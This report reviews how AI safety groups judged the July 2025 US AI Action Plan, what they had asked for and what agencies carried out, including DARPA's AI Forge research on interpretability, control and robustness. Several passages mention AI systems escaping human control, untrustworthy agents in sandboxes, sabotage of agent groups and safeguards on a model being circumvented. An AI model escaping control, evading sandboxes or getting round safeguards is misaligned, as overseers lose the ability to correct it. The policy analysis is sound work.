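# How AI safety organizations judged the July 2025 US AI Action Plan

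## The plan and the groups that assessed it

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists more than 90 steps that federal agencies could take to speed up the development and use of American AI. The White House published it on 23 July 2025 under the banner "Winning the Race". Most of its 23 pages concern data centers, electricity, chip exports, worker training, and faster adoption of AI by government and industry. A few deal with the technology's dangers. Organizations that work on the worst of those dangers published their judgments within days. Most had expected the White House to ignore them, and most praised parts of the plan but criticized what it left out.

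### Origin and authorship

President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025, in the first week of his second term. Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", gave his advisers 180 days to write it (Mintz, 2025) and set them the goal of "global AI dominance". On 6 February the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science staff, asked the public what the plan should contain, and it accepted comments until 15 March.

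The government received 10,068 of those comments, according to the catalog kept by NITRD, the federal office for computing research that helped run the consultation. That count excludes duplicates and submissions that did not answer the question, which staff removed. The White House (2025) put the total at over 10,000 when it released the comments in April. Two lower counts date from March, before the government had released any comments. Mintz reported 8,755 on 21 March, and four days later Lima-Strong (2025), in *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*, reported over 8,000, citing the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

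Several of the groups that later judged the plan had sent in submissions. The bluntest was probably *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) told the White House that AI poses existential risks to humanity. MIRI asked for coordination with China on AI governance and for restrictions on the spread of dangerous AI.

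Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the president's special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who signed in his other role as national security adviser. Dean Ball, who is not named in the plan, did much of the writing. He joined OSTP as a senior policy advisor in mid-April 2025 and left in August, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a Statecraft interview from shortly after he left, Ball said that for most of the process "I personally held the pen".

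Whoever drafts a government document also decides between agencies' conflicting comments. Ball sent each agency only the passages that touched its work, so approval became 20 to 40 small parallel negotiations, and no department could comment on the whole strategy until the end. He used AI models to rehearse the objections he was likely to get. He told Statecraft that by late April the draft was about three-quarters the same as the published version, and that he had done most of the research before he entered the White House.

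A small group therefore had a lot of influence over which technical ideas went into the plan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* (2025) attributes the plan's sensible parts to its developers' expertise and its troubling parts to the administration's wider agenda. Ball has since moved to industry. Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* quotes his announcement that he would join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a team that advises the company's leadership on AI policy.

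### What the plan contains

The plan has three parts, or "pillars". "Accelerate AI Innovation" is the longest, with 15 headings that range from deregulation to military adoption to basic research. "Build American AI Infrastructure" has eight, on permits, the power grid, chip factories, skilled trades and cybersecurity. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" has seven, on exporting American AI to allies and controlling what reaches rivals. Each heading is followed by a paragraph of argument and then bullet points, the "Recommended Policy Actions", most of which name the agency that should act.

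Safety groups assessed the plan using terms that the White House only partly shares. They use "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether from misuse, an accident or an AI's own behavior. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them.

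Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. Two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describe it as "powerful AI systems operating outside of any human's control". In the plan, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio write often about frontier models but never mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control.

The provisions that safety groups cared about are scattered across all three pillars:

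- Interpretability, control and robustness: a program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to find out why models produce the outputs they do and how to keep them reliable.
- Evaluation: better methods for testing what a model can do and how it behaves.
- Government testing: checks of frontier models for cyberattack and weapons risks by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office formerly named the AI Safety Institute.
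- Synthesis screening: federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that check both the sequence and the customer.
- Chip exports: location checks on advanced chips, and new controls on components of chipmaking machines.
- Security: help for AI developers against spies and insiders, and standards for high-security government data centers.
- Incident response: plans for AI failures inside the existing playbooks for cyber incidents.
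- Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify: federal encouragement, with the decision to release left to the developer.
- State laws: less federal AI money for states with "burdensome" AI rules.

### What force it has

The plan makes no law and appropriates no money, and none of its safety provisions obliges an AI company to do anything. Ball called it a "should" type of document, with no "shalls" in it, and said he had built the recommendations around what agencies could do with their existing legal authority and budgets. CSET, a center at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, also noted that the plan only makes proposals, and that these are limited by the tools the federal government has. The strongest verb in the safety provisions is "require", in the passage on synthetic DNA, but even there the White House is only recommending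 that someone impose a requirement.

On the same day, however, Trump signed three executive orders that do have force. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, pointed out that, unlike the plan, these orders bind federal agencies, within the limits of presidential power. They were:

- "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on the ideological neutrality of the language models that agencies buy;
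- "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", on quicker approval for data centers and the energy projects that supply them;
- "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export program.

Interpretability, model testing and biosecurity did not get executive orders. Jenny Marron, the director of policy at IAPS, immediately asked whether the security parts of the plan would get them too and, if not, what else would make agencies act on those parts at a time of staff and budget cuts.

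Groups that praised the plan's safety provisions in July 2025 were judging intentions that agencies might not carry out. OSTP controls no budget, and it had perhaps 25 or 30 people when Ball left. He told Statecraft that agencies carry out provisions that have deadlines or that the president is about to give a speech on. Beyond that, implementation depends on attention from the top: "If the White House cares, it'll get done." The law firm Akin Gump reported in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) that officials expected to put the plan's policies into practice within six to twelve months, but no agency was bound by that timetable. Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists warned in *What’s Progress and What’s Not in the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan would remain an aspiration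 without money, staff and clear timelines.

### Why safety groups expected little

Expectations before the release were "rock bottom", according to *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer. Its writer had expected a plan that would not even pay lip service to the risks. The previous six months had given plenty of reason to expect this.

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. It was the closest thing the country had to a federal safety duty on AI companies. The AI Action Plan lists the order among the Biden administration's "dangerous actions" and says it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

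Three weeks later, on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments that had begun in Britain in 2023 as a summit on AI safety. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that heavy regulation would favor the companies already on top and mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio quote that line in their introduction to the plan. In June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute.

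In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. The administration endorsed the idea, as Georgetown Law recounts, but Republican members of Congress resisted it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

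A ban on state laws mattered to safety groups because Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models, so a ban would have left developers with no binding rules. The lopsided vote showed that a bare moratorium had little support in the Senate, but not whether the White House had changed its mind. Many people in the field expected the plan, which came out three weeks later, to include a second attempt at a ban. Instead, it contained the milder clause on state funding.

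### The groups

Eleven organizations matter most here. Seven work mainly on AI and its severe risks. The other four are security or science organizations that first worked on nuclear weapons, disease or national defense and now also run programs on catastrophic AI risks. The division is not sharp. Americans for Responsible Innovation fits only loosely among the seven because it also works on everyday consumer harms. The Institute for Security and Technology, one of the four, has a working group on loss of control (IST, 2025) and was more critical of the plan on AGI than some of the seven were.

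The verdicts in the table vary in weight. Those of the Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Institute for Law & AI each come from one person's remarks to Transformer in the week of the release. The IAPS page collects signed comments by individual researchers, who emphasize different things. IST issued a formal statement. For three groups, the last column gives their interest in the plan. For MIRI, this is what it had asked for beforehand, and for the two organizations that specialize in biological threats, it is the provision closest to their work.

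| Group | What it is | Main concern | Verdict on the plan, or interest in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | AI safety group: research and advocacy | Catastrophic risk, including extinction | Safety policies are "a great step in the right direction"; worried by the race narrative |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | AI safety group: advocacy and grants | Extreme risks, above all loss of control | "At best a start" |
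| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | AI safety group: lobbying in Washington | Public safeguards for AI | "Cautiously promising" |
| IAPS | AI safety group: think tank | Security risks on the way to AGI | "A Very Promising Start", but light on transparency from American developers |
| Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) | AI safety group: legal research | Law that can cope with advanced AI | Shows awareness that safety and innovation do not conflict |
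| Alliance for Secure AI | AI safety group: public campaigning | Dangers of advanced AI | "Pretty happy" with a lot of it |
| MIRI | AI safety group: research | Extinction through smarter-than-human AI | Interest: coordination with China, limits on dangerous AI |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Science body: university center | Epidemics and engineered pathogens | Interest: synthesis screening |
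| Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) | Security body: nonprofit | Nuclear and biological weapons | Interest: synthesis screening, at home and abroad |
| Federation of American Scientists (FAS) | Science body: policy research | Evidence-based policy on science and security | Stephenson and colleagues: "many promising aspects", but "aspirational without funding" |
| IST | Security body: think tank | Security threats from new technology | "Heartened", but a "missed opportunity" on the future power of AI |

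## How favorable the verdicts were, and by what standard

Safety groups mostly praised the plan, but most also said it fell short. It looked much better than what they had feared in July 2025, but it met only some of the requests they had made to the White House in March, and for a couple of groups it amounted to a refusal. Its value also depended on how agencies would carry it out, and there was little evidence of that until 2026.

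### Compared with what they feared

In the week of the release, a Transformer writer who had talked to many people in the field reported that almost all of them were pleasantly surprised. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called parts of the plan a "step in the right direction". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) found the plan "cautiously promising", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with it.

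Kevin Frazier (2025), a law fellow at the University of Texas, noticed the same reaction at AI receptions on Capitol Hill. In *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*, he writes that the plan's safety provisions surprised people who worry about AI's risks. He thought their surprise was reasonable, since neither Trump's January order nor Vance's criticism of European regulation had hinted at such safeguards.

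Much of this praise, including the Center for AI Safety's, was for the plan's direction. Calling it a "step" or a "start" implies that it improves on what came before, but not that it is enough. Some of the praise also reflected relief at what the White House had refrained from doing. Transformer's writer compared the plan with "the regulatory apocalypse many feared" and listed the absence of a full moratorium on state AI laws among the reasons for cheer.

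*America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, gave the fullest explanation of the plan's favorable reception. Mowshowitz writes a long-running AI blog and is firmly among those worried about the technology's dangers. He wanted to know how one document could please both people who fear that AI will kill everyone and people who find that fear silly. Anthropic, a developer that talks a lot about safety, welcomed the plan, as did "Beff Jezos", the pseudonymous champion of building AI as fast as possible.

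Mowshowitz gives three reasons. The first is that the worried care mostly about actions and their consequences, while many of the unworried care about tone, and the plan combines a defiant tone with fairly responsible actions. The second is that both camps agree, for now, on what to do next. The worried had already lowered their hopes to what this administration might accept, and within those limits nearly everyone wants more electricity, more capable agencies, strong export controls and allies who use American AI. He argues that even someone who sees no danger beyond losing to China should want more spending on safety research and testing, because nobody can deploy a system they can't rely on. The third is that the plan was written by people who knew the subject, and readers on both sides could tell.

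Agreement on next steps is probably the main reason for the praise, but it also limits how much weight the praise deserves. The agreement would end once a safety measure had to slow AI development. Mowshowitz concedes that such a point exists, and the White House stopped well short of it.

His own verdict was "insufficient but helpful". He had been very worried that the plan would do more harm than good, but he ended up thanking the people who wrote it. Most of his objections concerned provisions with too little force behind them or subjects the White House had left out. His two worries about the text itself were that officials might police AI models for political bias and that they might go after state laws in general instead of a few bad ones. He doubted anyone could have got a much better plan past the people who had to approve it.

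Readers who applied a different standard were harsher. Congressional Democrats, who were comparing the plan with a federal safety law, were "alarmed by the absence of regulatory structure" and warned of a "wild west" for tech companies, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Among people closer to the safety groups, Harlan Stewart of MIRI saw some good ideas in the plan but thought it did not take the threat seriously. He compared it with the Manhattan Project, Operation Warp Speed and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

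These public statements are weak evidence of what the groups privately believed. Most are a sentence or two that one person gave a reporter within days of the release. A group that lobbies the administration has good reason to be gracious to officials who adopted its ideas and to praise the provisions it wants them to keep. The sample is also skewed, because Transformer's contacts and the guests at Frazier's receptions probably included few people who had given up on influencing federal policy.

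The statements show which provisions each group would endorse in public. Readers can roughly check whether those endorsements were sincere or merely polite, because several of the groups had told the White House what they wanted in March, before there was a plan.

### Compared with what they asked for

The Future of Life Institute made the most drastic requests. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a moratorium on developing systems that could escape human control, including any that can improve or copy themselves. It also called for a ban on models capable of superhuman persuasion, and for a compulsory off-switch in every advanced AI system that would halt it automatically when it behaved dangerously and that only a person could reset.

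Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) submitted 26 recommendations, many of them on drug discovery, batteries, job training and building permits. On catastrophic risk, it relied mainly on the government's buying power. To get federal contracts, developers of leading models would have to show that their systems had robust safeguards against helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction.

In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), IAPS mostly asked for things that agencies could do themselves. It wanted federal research on making AI secure and reliable, as well as new tests for whether a model deceives people or can automate AI research. It also wanted a testing center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. Finally, it proposed a council called REACT, through which the White House could quickly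 gather experts to assess a sudden AI threat.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments in response to the OSTP's Request for Information* (2025) mainly requested a new national security strategy for AI, part of which would prepare for AGI and the problem of keeping control over it. IST also wanted government help so that AI companies could voluntarily adopt "Security Level 5", the highest current grade of protection against foreign governments, within one to three months of deciding to.

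Besides its requests on China and dangerous AI, MIRI wanted the government to build up its own capacity. It argued that all these steps would improve American policy however likely one thinks extinction is. Other safety groups also submitted responses, including the Center for AI Policy, whose *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) describes today's AI as "fundamentally insecure and unreliable".

The table compares the main requests, apart from those on biosecurity, with the final text.

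| Group | Request in March 2025 | Result in the plan | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Moratorium on systems that could escape human control | Nothing | The whole request |
| FLI | Compulsory off-switch in advanced AI | Government research on AI control | No duty to install or test a shutdown mechanism |
| FLI | Chips that report their location and stop working unless someone renews their license | Agencies to explore location checks | Exploration only, and no licensing |
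| FLI | Labor Department to track job losses from AI | A research hub on AI and the labor market | Small |
| FLI, ARI | Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Nothing | The whole request |
| FLI, ARI | Incident reports from developers: compulsory within 72 hours (FLI), voluntary and confidential (ARI) | AI added to the government's cyber incident playbooks; more sharing of known vulnerabilities | No duty to report, and no special channel for dangerous behavior by a model |
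| ARI | Weapons safeguards as a condition of federal contracts | Political neutrality as a condition of federal contracts | No safety condition |
| ARI, IAPS | A strong federal center for testing AI | A large role for CAISI | No money attached |
| IAPS | AI security research as a priority in the national research plan | Interpretability, control and robustness as priorities there | Unknown budget |
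| IAPS | REACT council for sudden threats | Nothing | The whole request |
| IST | Help for AI companies to reach Security Level 5 | Cooperation with developers on security; standards for secure government data centers | No target for the companies' own sites |
| IST | National preparation for AGI | No mention of AGI | The whole request |
| MIRI | Coordination with China on AI governance | A push against Chinese influence in international bodies | The opposite of the request |
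| MIRI | Limits on the spread of dangerous AI | Tighter chip controls, but encouragement for open-weight models | No limit on releasing a model |

The requests that did well all leave the work to government agencies, which pay for the research, run the tests and share the warnings. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a catalog of AI laws and policies, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government. The plan adopted none of the requests for a new legal safety duty on companies that build models.

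Costs to developers don't fully explain which requests the White House accepted. It left out several that would have cost developers nothing or even helped them, including REACT and two from IST's submission, an antitrust exemption so that rival companies could work together on security and easier visas for foreign AI talent. Mowshowitz called the silence on skilled immigration a "glaring omission", though he realized that the people drafting the plan had no say over it. The White House also accepted measures that impose costs on other businesses, such as tougher export enforcement for chipmakers and synthesis screening for companies that sell DNA, but it spared the developers of frontier models from safety rules.

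The row on federal contracts is probably the most revealing. ARI wanted the government to use its purchasing to make developers meet a condition, and the White House did so for a different purpose. Under the executive order on "woke AI", agencies may buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Mowshowitz points out that the neutrality standard is easy to meet, since a vendor can comply by disclosing documents such as its test results or the standing instructions it gives the model. A similar disclosure rule for weapons safeguards would have been about as easy to meet. So the administration had no objection in principle to placing conditions on AI developers, but it placed none for safety.

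The comparison also suggests that the praise was mostly sincere, since the warmth of both groups' verdicts roughly matched how much they had received. IAPS got a good share of what it had requested and called the plan "a very promising start". Its staff singled out chip location checks, for which IAPS had requested a feasibility study in March. FLI got nothing on its main request and called the plan "at best a start".

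However, a match between a request and the plan doesn't mean the request caused it. Many of the roughly 10,000 comments must have overlapped, and Dean Ball had done most of his research before the comments could reach him at the White House.

### Compared with what agencies did

Several people warned at the time that the plan's execution would matter more than its text. On the day of the release, Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency actions that followed. Transformer's writer worried that the interpretability provision could turn out to be lip service because its funding was unknown. Jenny Marron of IAPS feared that agencies short of staff and money would have to choose which parts of the plan to carry out, when the first executive orders covered only the parts that speed up AI.

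Frazier had similar doubts. He expected some of the 90 recommendations to stall because no administration has the staff or political capital to pursue them all at once. He thought those on data centers and power plants would do best because Congress likes construction jobs. He was particularly worried about NIST, which had already lost many people when the White House assigned it to evaluate Chinese models, revise a risk framework and write security standards for data centers. The House's budget proposal would also cut its parent department's funding by 2.5 percent.

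The first attempts to track the plan's progress did not measure how much of it had been completed. CSET's tracker (2025), last updated in November 2025, lists the agency responsible for each provision but does not count finished actions.

In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the plan with Michael Kratsios as the only witness. The House Science Committee's briefing document for members, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), gives no count either, but it mentions some follow-up. The National Science Foundation had offered up to $100 million for laboratories that scientists can run remotely with AI. It had also put $75 million into open AI models for science, alongside $77 million from Nvidia. The document reports no new program for interpretability, model testing or synthesis screening, though it describes the plan's recommendations in these areas and cites bills the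 committee had passed.

GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*, a trade-press review from the following summer, gives a similar impression. Its list of major initiatives includes a federal research program called the Genesis Mission, a chatbot platform with more than 1.5 million military users, faster permits for data centers and a program to export American AI. None of them is a safety provision. USAi, which the government describes as an "evaluation" platform, lets agencies try out AI tools before adopting them.

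The best count comes from the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington think tank. It divides the plan into 103 recommendations, slightly more than the White House's own "more than 90", and gives their status as of 27 August 2026:

- Completed: 7
- Partly implemented: 54
- In progress: 9
- Not publicly verifiable: 33

By this count agencies had finished about 7 percent of the recommendations after thirteen months, although officials had expected to need twelve at most.

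An item counts as "completed" if an agency has produced the public document or program that the recommendation called for, whether or not it has changed anything. An item that is "not publicly verifiable" may be unfinished, abandoned or secret, and secrecy is a real possibility for work on weapons and intelligence. The Wilson Center found that agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and worse on those that required construction, money from Congress or the agreement of companies and foreign governments.

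Even the provisions backed by executive orders were far from finished. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its export program but had not publicly named a winner. The first data center projects had entered the faster permitting process, but there was no proof yet that it saved time.

Marron's fear about the security provisions came partly true. Trump later signed two national security memoranda. In one, he told agencies to plan for high-security computing and set up security partnerships with companies, and the other dealt with cloud security. CAISI published evaluations of several Chinese models, though the public record doesn't show what other agencies did with the results. On synthesis screening, the auditors found no new enforcement mechanism across the government. The safety provisions weren't simply abandoned, but the clearest signs of new money are elsewhere. The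 remote laboratories, which speed up research, had grown into a $400 million network.

### Proposals or rhetoric

All of these comparisons judge the plan by its proposals, which some people in the safety community thought was a mistake. Mowshowitz's review also appeared on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI and extinction. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, replied that the plan was close to the worst piece of policy work he had ever seen.

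Habryka's objection starts with the plan's opening paragraphs, in which the White House describes a race for global dominance and promises a golden age to the winner. He thinks the race itself could kill everyone, in which case the drafters' competence makes things worse because it serves a terrible goal. He compared himself to an analyst who has spent a career trying to prevent nuclear war. The government announces that it will triple its arsenal, and the analyst's colleagues applaud because the announcement also mentions iodine pills for the fallout.

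Mowshowitz answered that one has to separate the rhetoric from the proposals. He agreed that the rhetoric was terrible, though he had expected worse. But he didn't see how it made an international treaty any less likely than it had been the week before, and he stood by his praise for the proposals.

Habryka replied that rhetoric is most of what matters in a document like this. The plan has no legal force and many of its provisions are vague, so he argued that officials will interpret it according to its general message, dropping provisions that conflict with that message and adding ideas that suit it. He also reviewed each of the plan's 30 headings and marked about half as bad. He liked the research on AI control and the planning for AI incidents, but disliked the section on evaluations because he expected better tests to help developers build more capable models faster.

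He also objected to the word "good". He argued that if Mowshowitz meant the plan was terrible but better than anything else this administration would produce, he should have written that, because most readers would take "a good plan" at face value. This seems right, and it applies to a lot of the praise from July 2025.

After the two had talked, Mowshowitz wrote that he should have put more emphasis on how bad he found the rhetoric and the administration's overall course, and that he would say so in a later post. He did not take back his view of the proposals. Another commenter thought he had conceded too much. This commenter argued that the safety community had almost no influence in Washington, so any concession to it was remarkable, and that Mowshowitz was more useful explaining which provisions deserved work than joining a partisan argument about tone. A different critic questioned whether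 the plan was competent, given that the administration was already acting against the plan's recommendations on energy, chips, science and foreign talent.

Habryka's prediction has proved right, at least on state laws. The plan contains only a mild clause about funding, but in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge. A month later the Justice Department created a task force whose only job is to fight such laws in court. This policy is much more aggressive than the one safety groups were relieved to read in July, and it matches the plan's rhetoric better than its provisions.

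The prediction was less accurate about dangerous models. CAISI continued testing. The Wilson Center reports that in June 2026 the administration used export controls to temporarily restrict foreign access to a new Anthropic model, after the company's partners had found ways around the model's safeguards. The plan did not call for this, and someone who had read only its opening paragraphs would not have expected it.

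## Research on interpretability, control and robustness

The plan's first pillar includes a section titled "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", which safety groups welcomed with few reservations. Even Oliver Habryka liked the research on AI control it covers. The section has since led to a federal program called AI Forge, though by autumn 2026 there was no public sign that the program had funded any research.

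### What the three terms mean

The White House did not define the terms. The fullest official definitions are in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the research agenda for the program.

DARPA defines interpretability as the science of making an AI system's behavior, decisions and impacts understandable to people. That definition includes methods that only observe a system from the outside, which would help an operator without access to the model's internals. Most researchers use the word more narrowly, for the study of what happens inside a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* compares it to an MRI scan, which gives doctors a picture of processes they otherwise can't see.

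AI control refers to techniques for building systems that reliably do what people intend. It includes ways to specify goals, prevent unintended actions and correct a system quickly. Many safety researchers use the term only for measures that would still work if the system were trying to get around them.

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone deliberately attacks it.

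Suppose an army uses a model to search drone footage for missile launchers, and the model flags a truck. Interpretability research would help an analyst find out whether the model recognized a launch tube or only the snow on the ground, which appeared in most of its training pictures of launchers. If the model can also direct the drones, but only with an officer's approval, AI control covers the software that keeps it from sending a drone without approval and the means of stopping it if it does so anyway. A robust model would still find the launchers if the enemy had painted misleading patterns on them or slipped doctored pictures into the training data.

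Progress on one of these problems doesn't guarantee progress on the others. The analyst might understand exactly how a painted roof fools the model but still be unable to prevent it. A model that no enemy can fool might still send drones without permission.

### What the White House recommended

The White House says technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes it hard to predict what a system will do and hard to use it where "lives are at stake". It argues that breakthroughs in this research would let the government make full use of AI in national security, which would mean using AI more in some of the most dangerous settings. People who worry about catastrophic risk can want the same research for a different reason, because nobody can rule out hidden bad behavior in a system nobody understands.

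Three recommended actions follow:

- A technology program on all three subjects, led by DARPA together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research.
- Priority for the three subjects in the forthcoming National AI R&D Strategic Plan, the document meant to guide federal spending on AI research.
- A hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, security holes and "use control".

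None of the three actions has a budget or a deadline. The American Enterprise Institute's *What to Watch* (2025), an article from a conservative think tank, points out that about a third of the actions in the whole plan also have no lead agency. One of these is the hackathon, which the White House assigned jointly to the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, the NSF and unnamed academic partners.

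### Why safety groups welcomed it

*Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by Brandie Nonnecke of Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts this research "at the heart" of the plan and treats the opacity of AI models as a serious national security risk. The description is generous, since the research takes up one of the plan's 30 headings. Nonnecke also says the provision calls for "major investment", but the White House named no sum.

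Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, listed the research on interpretability, control and robustness among the ten best things in the plan and expected all three actions to help secure frontier models. The Center for AI Safety praised the plan's safety policies as a group.

Other groups offered praise and asked for more. Stephenson and colleagues wanted the government to build open resources, standard benchmarks and a repository of techniques that the whole field could share. They also wanted agencies to prefer interpretable systems when buying AI, especially for high-stakes uses, and to sign research agreements with AI companies so that outside specialists could look for weaknesses in critical systems. They suggested transparency and explainability as an alternative to the White House's rule against "ideological bias", arguing that there is no standard definition of a model free from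 such bias.

Joe O'Brien of IAPS wanted the new programs to cover topics that industry neglects, such as what happens when many AI agents interact. This seems like the right test for public money. A federal grant adds little if a company would have done the work anyway, but it may be the only funding for a problem that no single company is responsible for.

Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, saw a further benefit, arguing that military and intelligence agencies should not just take whatever AI the market offers and can signal to developers that they want systems they can understand and control.

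The American Enterprise Institute was less impressed than any of the safety groups. It called the recommendations "modest given the potential risks" and said that the partnership between DARPA, CAISI and the NSF lacked the necessary urgency and scale. It wanted a dedicated national effort centered on interpretability. This is unusual criticism from a think tank that also wants the government to cut red tape for AI, and it is unclear why the safety groups didn't emphasize the same point more.

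### What followed

DARPA did start the program. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, who agreed on the problems to work on. On 1 June DARPA announced AI Forge, which it developed jointly with the NSF and in close collaboration with CAISI. Universities had three weeks to express interest, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

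The research agenda consists of 15 challenges, five each for interpretability, control and robustness, and DARPA intends to update it every six months. One interpretability challenge is to find the step that caused a failure when the failure appears only after a long series of steps. For control, DARPA wants models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask a person for help when the stakes are high. It also wants better sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can reach. Their designers are to assume that the agent inside may not be trustworthy, perhaps because it has learned goals that differ from its operators'. The Action Plan contains no statement this direct about whether AI agents can be trusted.

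O'Brien's topic also appears there, under robustness. The challenge is to design groups of agents that keep cooperating safely after an enemy has taken over some members or sent false messages to the group. This covers sabotage better than accidents, where agents together produce a bad result without being attacked.

GovSignals, the company that runs AI Forge's online platform, says in *About AI Forge* that each university may submit one proposal per round. A governing council invites some teams to a "Pitch Day", and the winners have twelve months to do the work. In the first round, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead, with computing costs listed separately. Matthew Marge, DARPA's program manager for AI Forge, had mentioned a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more in a letter reproduced in the LessWrong post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.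 Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, and national laboratories can't take part, which excludes quite a few people who could do this research well.

DARPA's program page gives no total budget. Twenty projects at the first round's maximum would cost $30 million, not counting computing. That is a small fraction of the $400 million for remote laboratories.

In August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. In October DARPA's page still described the forum that would choose and fund the projects as a future body, although the page may have been out of date. More than a year after the White House recommended the program, it had a good research agenda and plenty of willing universities, but no visible research. That is slow for a field in which the leading models change every few months, though less so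 for a new government program that had to bring together three agencies and eight competing companies.

The R&D Strategic Plan made less visible progress. OSTP had already asked the public for ideas before the AI Action Plan came out. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) gives 29 May 2025 as the closing date and describes the strategic plan as a map of federal research for the next three to five years. The plan does not seem to have been published by the summer of 2026. NITRD still listed the comments as its top item that June, and Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported in August that OSTP "still owes an AI plan", which may well be this one. Neither fact is conclusive. Until the plan is published, nobody can check whether it gives interpretability, control and robustness the priority that the White House recommended.

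OSTP did set research priorities in a memo, which Axios covered in *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). In the memo, Kratsios and Russell Vought, the president's budget director, put AI and quantum computing at the top of the list for fiscal year 2027. But an agency could follow it without funding interpretability, control or robustness, for example by spending its whole AI budget on making models more capable or on using them in chemistry.

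It is unclear whether the hackathon has taken place.

### Whether the research will make AI safer

The case for this part of the plan as a safety measure is roughly that too little money goes into understanding and controlling AI, that federal funding would produce more of this research, and that the companies that build the leading models would use the results.

The claim of underfunding is only partly convincing. DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff", but it is justifying its own program and discussing the special needs of national security, such as an agent that works with files at several levels of secrecy and must never leak information from one level to another. Companies have commercial reasons to work on the more general problems, since customers don't want a model that a hacker can hijack.

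However much the companies spend, it hasn't been enough. The American Enterprise Institute cites a paper in which researchers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic warn that people may be losing the ability to understand advanced models. DARPA said in a June 2026 assessment that "interpretability methods do not currently scale." Specialists still have to craft many explanations by hand, which becomes impractical as models grow and spread to more uses.

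Many methods also find only correlations. In the example of the missile launchers, such a method might show that a part of the model that responds to snow was active when the model flagged the truck. To show that the snow caused the decision, a researcher would have to switch that part off and see whether the model still flagged the truck. DARPA thinks academics have laid promising foundations for such causal work, but it wants methods that an operator could rely on in a real mission, and those don't exist yet.

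One remedy is to have AI write the explanations, but DARPA warns that this could produce fluent accounts that don't match what the model did, and that people would trust them too much. Half-successful interpretability could therefore be worse for safety than none. A commander who knows that a system is a black box will probably be careful with it, but one who has a plausible but false explanation may not be.

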